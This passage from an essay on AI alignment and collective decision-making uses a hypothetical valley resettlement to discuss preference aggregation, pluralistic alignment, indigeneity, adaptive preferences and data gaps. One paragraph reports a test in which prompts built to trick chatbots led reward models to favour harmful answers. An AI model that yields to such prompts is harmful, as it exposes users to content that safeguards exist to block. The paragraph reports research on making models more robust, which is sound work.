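More anonymous comparisons would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average well-being from them, however many it has. Asking raters how much they gain or lose would supply the missing information, but it would also give more influence to people who have extreme views or are willing to exaggerate. The Borda rule already gives raters a reason to misreport.

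Their partial remedy is to train software to predict a range of scores for each option, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, the ordinary scoring model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A version that used the low end of each range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. In the valley, a wide range for Plan A would show the agency that a high average concealed some severe losses. Choosing by the low end would favour whoever stands to lose most, so the agency would have to defend that choice like any other weighting.

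All these methods treat people's preferences as fixed before anyone asks about them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) dispute this assumption in *Constructive Alignment*, citing research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect many different values, took shape as a research programme in 2024. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three forms it could take. A model could set out the whole range of reasonable answers, which in the valley would mean presenting the case for every plan. It could adopt a particular group's values on request, for example by ranking the plans as a herder would. Or it could give different answers in the same proportions as a population would, recommending each plan as often as people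 favour it. Presenting every case suits an adviser, but a system that has to carry out one plan still needs a rule for choosing it.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers already choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, and should make these choices deliberately, with the help of voting theory. Arrow's theorem doesn't undermine this proposal, since developers who know that every rule has a defect can at least choose which defect to accept.

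In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When the answers are all alike, raters cannot show that they wanted something different. Prompting the models for contrasting answers made it easier to learn what different groups preferred. Similarly, an agency that offers the valley three versions of a grain scheme will not learn from the votes that some people wanted a fishery.

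In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the average satisfaction that a training method achieves with the best it could have achieved. In the worst cases, standard methods did far worse than a rival that looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. For the valley's cycle, the rival method would choose each plan with a probability of one third. Choosing at random is sensible for a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, but an agency can clear a valley only once, so it would have to decide by lottery what happens to 5,000 people's homes.

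LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that better training can settle such conflicts. He argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He shares Korinek and Balwit's worry about systems that serve one group at another's expense, and wants permanent institutions in which affected people can contest a system's goals. He offers a framework for finding such failures but does not test a remedy. The valley case supports his diagnosis, since every rule in the table above works as intended and each favours a different group.

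### Many local systems instead of one objective

Another response is to stop looking for a single objective. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that members of a society would share one goal if they understood each other properly. They think laws, customs and other ways of resolving conflicts hold societies together despite lasting disagreement, and that trying to align everyone may mean that one group imposes its values on the rest. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), Leibo and several of the same co-authors proposed that communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and that many centres of authority share in governing these systems.

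For the valley, this could mean three planning systems. The residents' system would schedule their crops, the herders' would plan grazing routes, and the city's would buy and store food. Each community could use weights that the others would reject, and nobody would need to value a burial ground in tonnes of grain. This works well for decisions that affect only the people who make them, as many farming decisions do.

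Separate local systems work less well for land and water. The valley cannot hold both a grain scheme and five villages, and a canal that helps one group may dry out another's pasture. Local systems would still need a joint body, as the Balinese subaks do, to manage whatever crosses their boundaries.

The joint body may find it easier to settle one question at a time than to choose a whole plan, because the possible answers to a single question often lie along a line. Suppose the valley wants the canal to take 10 per cent of the river, the herders want 30 and the city wants 60, and each group likes a figure less the further it is from the one it wants. Then 30 per cent beats every other figure in a majority vote, and no cycle can arise. But separate votes on different questions can produce a combination that makes no sense, such as a large canal with hardly any fields to water, so somebody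 has to check that the answers fit together.

Dividing up the decisions also favours whoever holds the resources at the start. If the valley's system controls the valley's land, the residents in effect have the right to refuse, and the city gets only the grain they choose to sell. If a national ministry controls the land, local systems can adjust only the details of a plan the ministry has already chosen. Hungry people who own no land would have little to decide with a system of their own, so they would still depend on other communities being obliged to help feed them.

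## Who speaks for a community, and which communities are counted

Before a community can refuse a plan, vote on it or run its own planning system, somebody has to decide who belongs to the community and who speaks for it. The consent rule set out earlier uses a single answer for each community, and any measure of continuity requires a list of the communities whose survival counts. Since the 1960s, anthropologists have given good reasons to distrust such lists.

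### Where a community begins and ends

Anthropologists once commonly divided the world into separate peoples, each with its own culture and identifiable by a list of customs. The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth attacked this view in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969). According to Eriksen and Jakoubek, the book became a standard reference on ethnicity.

Barth had worked among the Pathans, or Pashtuns. Those in the southern mountains thought the Pathans of Swat, further north, lived so differently that they were "no longer Pathan". Anyone classifying groups by their institutions would have reached the same conclusion, because Swat looked more like the neighbouring Panjab. But when Barth explained conditions in the north, the southerners grudgingly accepted that the people of Swat were Pathans too, and that they themselves might live the same way there.

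He concluded that an ethnic group exists when people identify themselves as members and others identify them the same way. The group continues as long as people still distinguish members from outsiders, even if its customs and organisation change and individuals join or leave. A village that switches from millet to maize is still the same community by this test too.

For a planner, though, Barth's test is too easy to pass. The valley's 5,000 residents could scatter across a city, lose their neighbours, fields and council, and still call themselves valley people two generations later. The agency has to track those losses separately from identity.

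Outsiders often decide what a community is supposed to look like. *Indigeneity, Capitalism, and the Management of Dispossession* (Li, 2010) describes how colonial officials, and later experts and campaigners, promoted collective land that nobody could sell, so that small farmers would not gradually lose it through debt. They believed they were confirming an existing custom, but many rural people did not fit the scheme, and some demanded individual title. The paper also summarises Li's research on Indonesian highlanders who went from shared access to private plots between 1990 and 2006. Close relatives shut each other out by planting tree crops, and some people ended up with no land. To get a single answer from that community, a planner would have needed landowners and their landless relatives to agree.

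Li's earlier article, *Articulating Indigenous Identity in Indonesia* (2000), compares two groups on Sulawesi at a time when the government held that Indonesia had no indigenous people, or that all Indonesians were equally indigenous. People around Lake Lindu, who faced a hydroelectric dam, presented themselves as an indigenous people and won support from activists. The Lauje hill farmers had no such conflict to draw attention to them, and outsiders hardly recognised them as a people. Li thinks the Lindu identity drew on real history and was not fake. But a list of protected communities will tend to favour groups that already have allies.

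### The dispute over indigeneity

*The return of the native* (2003), by the anthropologist Adam Kuper, is the best-known attack on indigenous land claims. Kuper argued that these claims rely on an outdated idea of unchanging primitive cultures, and that in practice they depend on ancestry. His shorter version in New Humanist, *Return of the Native*, gives the example of Labrador in Canada, where Inuit and the descendants of European settlers had intermarried for generations and lived in much the same way. According to Kuper, the government excluded these Settlers from collective land claims because they could not prove aboriginal descent, while someone who had always lived in a distant city and spoke no native language could qualify through their grandparents.

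The South African government gave people classified as Khomani San the right to hunt and graze animals in part of a national park. Only about a dozen people in the country still spoke the Khomani language. Neighbours whom the apartheid state had classified as Coloured did not get these rights, and people began searching their family trees for a San grandparent. Donors also tended to regard San who kept livestock as less authentic, although many Kalahari San depended on goats and sheep to survive.

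Kenrick (2011), in *Unthinking Eurocentrism*, replied that these rights are redress for dispossession and that Kuper had misdescribed them as privilege. He also relayed a factual correction from two other scholars, who wrote that Settlers and businesses holding land in the Labrador claim area had equal rights to it. He disputed that such claims set poor people against each other, citing Brazil, where indigenous groups, descendants of escaped slaves and landless peasants campaigned together to recover land from tree plantations.

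Barnard took a position between the two. He thought the philosophical premises of "indigenous peoples" were fairly easy to challenge, but the practical case for keeping the term was harder to dismiss. Guenther, in *The concept of indigeneity*, supported Barnard's view that the term is a legal concept that describes a group's relation to others and needs no single definition.

Kenrick's reply, like the earlier argument for a people's authority over its land, does not depend on a theory of ancient culture. But it does not help an official decide whether a particular household belongs to the group. An agency can avoid part of the problem by asking about residence when it plans to remove people, and about history when it decides who holds title or is owed redress. Under Stilz's argument for a right to stay where one has built a life, the Settler and the Inuit next door would both have a say over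 their own removal. The agency would still need a rule for people who live elsewhere but have an inherited claim, such as herders who come only in the dry season.

### Disagreement inside a community

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) that defenders of group rights overlook differences of power within groups, especially between men and women. She argued that they also give too little attention to the home, where children learn much of their culture and where the division of work affects who has time for public life. A village council open to everyone can still hear mostly from men if it meets while the women are cooking.

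In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin described an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims protested that the court should not interpret their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that overrode the judgment. The court's 2001 interpretation of the act restored much of the protection. At a minimum, Okin demanded that anyone who claims rights for a group make sure its women are consulted.

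Suppose the valley has 3,000 adults, half of them women, and the agency offers payment for Plan A to whoever holds the land title, usually a man. If 1,200 men and 450 women vote for the plan, it passes with 55 per cent, although 70 per cent of women oppose it. If the agency asks only household heads, it may find 80 per cent support and no sign of a dispute.

Discussions of such conflicts usually start with Kymlicka's distinction between two kinds of group right. *External protections* limit what the wider society can do to the group, such as buying its land. *Internal restrictions* limit what members can do, such as criticising the elders or marrying outsiders. As a liberal, Kymlicka defends external protections that correct an unfair disadvantage and generally opposes internal restrictions.

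Individual rights alone may not protect a minority from outsiders. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, points out that a government can use settlement policy to disempower a minority without violating any member's civil or political rights. If Plan B leaves 4,000 residents in the valley and brings in 4,500 workers and relatives, the newcomers will have a majority on the council, and the old residents will lose control of their water even though they all keep their votes.

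Okin objected that Kymlicka's test mainly catches formal and public restrictions, while much inequality begins informally in the household. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley saw a deeper problem with cultural rights, and questioned whether protecting a group from outsiders leaves its members' freedom intact. For example, a ban on selling land to outsiders is an external protection, but Kymlicka acknowledged that it also prevents members from using their fields as security for loans.

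Membership rules are even harder to deal with. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose children the rule excluded, sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim. The Pueblo kept its authority over membership, and her children remained excluded. An agency that asks only members for consent accepts such rules, even if the excluded people live in the valley and would have to move.

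### The right to leave

Some liberals would let a community keep its own rules as long as members can leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends this view because it gives the state little power to decide which ways of life are acceptable. It also suits a planner, who could protect the community and offer unhappy members a way out.

But leaving can be very expensive. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony after changing their religion asked for a share of its property. The Hutterites hold goods in common, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the men were entitled to nothing. A girl who marries young, with little schooling and no money of her own, has even less chance of making a life elsewhere.

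The difficulty of leaving also affects people who stay. Okin used the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that how easily people can leave influences how much say they have. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife cannot, he has more power in their disagreements. Similarly, a village council has more reason to listen to young people if they are able to leave.

Letting everyone take a share of the land would give people a real option to leave, but it could break up the community. An equal share of the valley's farmland is 2,920 ÷ 5,000 = 0.584 hectares. If 500 young people left with their shares, the village would have to divide or sell 292 hectares, a tenth of its land. Collective title is meant to prevent this piecemeal loss. Public money for training and rent would be better, as with the scholarships suggested after the evidence from Heimaey. That money should not depend on accepting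 Plan A, or the agency would be buying votes.

### Preferences shaped by a lack of choice

Sen's warning that people may stop wanting what they cannot have also applies to the wish to stay. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a title taken from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. Someone who prefers the village after trying city life has learned something, but someone who prefers it only because the city is closed to them may change their mind once they are able to move there.

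Sen used a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, to show how badly this can distort reports of welfare. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows, whose position was generally worse, were so much healthier. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women near Mahbubnagar in southern India who lacked reliable clean water but felt no anger about it until a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh summarises Okin's related view that many cultures condition women to accept a subordinate position.

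An official in the valley could use this idea to dismiss any refusal, by claiming that residents who reject Plan A have adapted to poverty while those who accept it are being sensible. Acceptance should be treated with the same suspicion. People may agree to leave because they have learned that officials always win, and resettled families may say they are satisfied because complaining never helped. Hungry people elsewhere may also understate how much they need the grain.

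The philosopher Uma Narayan warned against treating women in traditional communities as either dupes or prisoners, because many bargain within rules they dislike and know what they gain by it. The philosopher Serene Khader argued in 2011 that people with adaptive preferences can still reason about their own lives, so outsiders should discuss a suspect preference with them before trying to change it. This is sound advice for the agency. If it thinks residents refuse because they have never seen an alternative, it can pay for them to visit a resettled village without an official present, improve the school, and ask again. It can also talk to people who came back from the city, though they are likely to be the ones who disliked it. If residents still refuse, the theory of adaptive preferences does not justify recording their answer as a yes.

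### Hungry people without a delegate

The people who would eat Plan A's grain may have no representative. The valley has a council, but the 40,000 recipients live in rented rooms, on building sites and in settlements the city does not recognise, and they do not know each other. Many do not know that the plan exists, and nobody can identify them until the agency decides how to distribute the food.

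City residents as a group often have considerable political power. The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1981 that African governments kept crop prices low partly because they feared urban unrest more than the anger of scattered farmers. But a minister who wants cheap bread for the capital does not necessarily speak for its hungriest people, and the valley's residents are right to be suspicious when he claims to.

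People outside recognised communities can organise. In 1985, when Bombay was preparing to evict people who lived on its pavements, the charity SPARC worked with them to count about 6,000 households and published the results as *We, the Invisible*. The pavement dwellers could then use this evidence in negotiations with the city. Where no such group exists, the agency could draw a panel by lot from people who use food relief, pay them for their time and give them their own adviser. However, a random panel can miss small groups. If one recipient in 50 belongs to a group, a panel of 50 will include nobody from it about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

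### Members not yet born

At 25 births a year per 1,000 people, the valley's 5,000 people would have 125 children a year, or another 5,000 in 40 years. None of those children can vote on a permanent move. A settlement can also leave out people born later, as happened in Alaska. A 1971 law gave land and money to corporations owned by Alaska Natives, but people born after it passed did not automatically receive shares, and New Humanist reports bitter conflicts over this. Congress later let the corporations issue shares to younger people, but existing shareholders had to agree to dilute their own. An agency that pays for the valley should set aside part of the money for people born later, so they don't have to rely on the generosity of those who already hold it.

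A guardian of the kind Goodin proposed for future people faces what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If everyone moves, people will meet different partners and have children at different times, so most of the children born after Plan A would never have existed under Plan C. Hardly any of them could complain that they would have been better off in the valley. The guardian can still compare how children would live under each plan, for example whether they would eat well and have land or work, without claiming to represent particular individuals.

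### People missing from the data

HLPE-FSN warns that many people without a delegate are also missing from the agency's figures. The panel defines a *data desert* as a systematic absence of reliable, representative data about a population or place, which leaves its people out of decisions that rely on data. In its 2026 note, the panel reports that these deserts often coincide with threatened food security, as in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. Citing the UN Development Programme, it adds that large parts of a population can become invisible to algorithms where digital records are sparse.

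Suppose a city and a remote district each have 40,000 hungry people, but the optimiser has records for everyone hungry in the city and only 10,000 in the district. If it distributes 40,000 rations in proportion to recorded need, the city receives 32,000 and the district 8,000.

| | City | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry people | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Hungry people with records | 40,000 | 10,000 |
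| Rations allocated | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of hungry people fed | 80% | 20% |

The formula treats every recorded person equally, and an audit using the same records would find nothing wrong. HLPE-FSN therefore recommends collecting representative data over correcting a model's output afterwards. A district's data can be good on average and still leave out half of its adults. HLPE-FSN also cites research from rural India, where women had less access to mobile phones and so lost out when the state moved benefits, banking and civic participation onto phones.

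The organisations that collect food data also have gaps in their rules. *Seeing Everything from Nowhere* (Monsalve Suárez, 2026) assessed FAO's data governance against human rights standards and found that peasants, Indigenous Peoples, women and workers had no structured way to take part in FAO's decisions about digital technology. FAO's data rules did not include gender equality as a principle. Nor did FAO have a rule on how consent should apply to satellite and map data about Indigenous land, although about half of its major digital projects use such data. Users in countries under US sanctions could not access one of its mapping platforms because it depended on American cloud companies.

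Monsalve Suárez works at FIAN International, and IT for Change published her assessment. Both organisations campaign on these issues. She relied on documents and interviews with some FAO officials, could not obtain several important papers, and did not study effects on the ground. Her work is good evidence of what FAO's written rules omit, but it does not establish how much harm has followed. FAO told her that users of its Open Foris mapping tools keep ownership of the data they enter.

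Collecting more data can harm the people it describes. One framework that Monsalve Suárez uses includes a right to remain invisible, and HLPE-FSN notes that investors can use information gathered from farmers to revalue land and decide where to speculate. Yet an optimiser can respect customary land only if there is some record of it. Residents might resolve this by keeping a detailed map themselves, as FUMA Gaskiya keeps its research data, and giving the agency only what it needs to recognise their claim. A hungry family seeking food relief is much less able to negotiate what it discloses.

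### Testing whether representatives represent

An agency can test a community's answer by asking subgroups separately. In the valley, women, tenants, landless families, young adults and seasonal herders could each meet without the council and vote by secret ballot. Colonial officials relied on chiefs to organise the Tonga's removal, and such meetings would have shown them how little authority many of those chiefs had.

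An agency that wants the land could exploit this method by inventing subgroups until it found one that agreed. When Okin proposed that younger women who were not "co-opted" should take part in negotiations about group rights, Bhabha objected in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that this smacked a little of "divide and rule". It would be safer to let residents define the groups, for example by granting a separate hearing to any 50 adults who ask for one. Giving each group a veto would make agreement nearly impossible, but if support differs widely between groups, the agency should reconsider the terms. If women reject Plan A because their husbands would receive the payment, joint payment might change their vote.

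A community should also be able to revise its consent while there is still something to decide. Suppose the agency carries out Plan A one village at a time, with a year between moves, and each village's land adds 1,752 tonnes a year. Before each move, the remaining villages can look at the actual harvest, visit the people who have left, and vote again. Over the first five years the scheme would produce 26,280 extra tonnes, against 43,800 if everyone moved at once. The difference is enough for 80,000 full rations for a year, so the delay would seriously harm hungry people unless the agency can buy grain in the meantime. This safeguard also helps the last village far more than the first. The first village's houses and fields should therefore stay intact for as long as possible so that its people can return.

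People who think their representatives have failed them, or that the data about them are wrong, need somewhere to appeal. For public uses of AI, HLPE-FSN asks who is responsible when a system fails, how anyone detects errors, and whether the people affected can contest them. A resident of the valley should be able to see which community the software has assigned her to, what answer it has recorded for her, and how to correct either. The appeal body needs the power to stop bulldozing while it investigates.

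Sometimes the people affected cannot safely appeal for themselves. In 1999 the World Bank planned to help China resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in a part of Qinghai province where Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, a group based in Washington, complained to the bank's Inspection Panel on behalf of local people. The panel found that the bank had broken its own rules, and that fear made it hard for local people to speak freely. China withdrew its request for bank funding in 2000 and said it would carry out the project itself. A right to appeal that only the official community leader could use would have been useless there. But an outside group can also misjudge what local people want, so the investigators had to visit the area and ask them.

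The poor farmers who hoped to move to Qinghai's irrigated land also had a stake in that appeal. Likewise, people who need the valley's grain should be able to appeal if the agency drops Plan A, and to ask whether it has found them another source of food.
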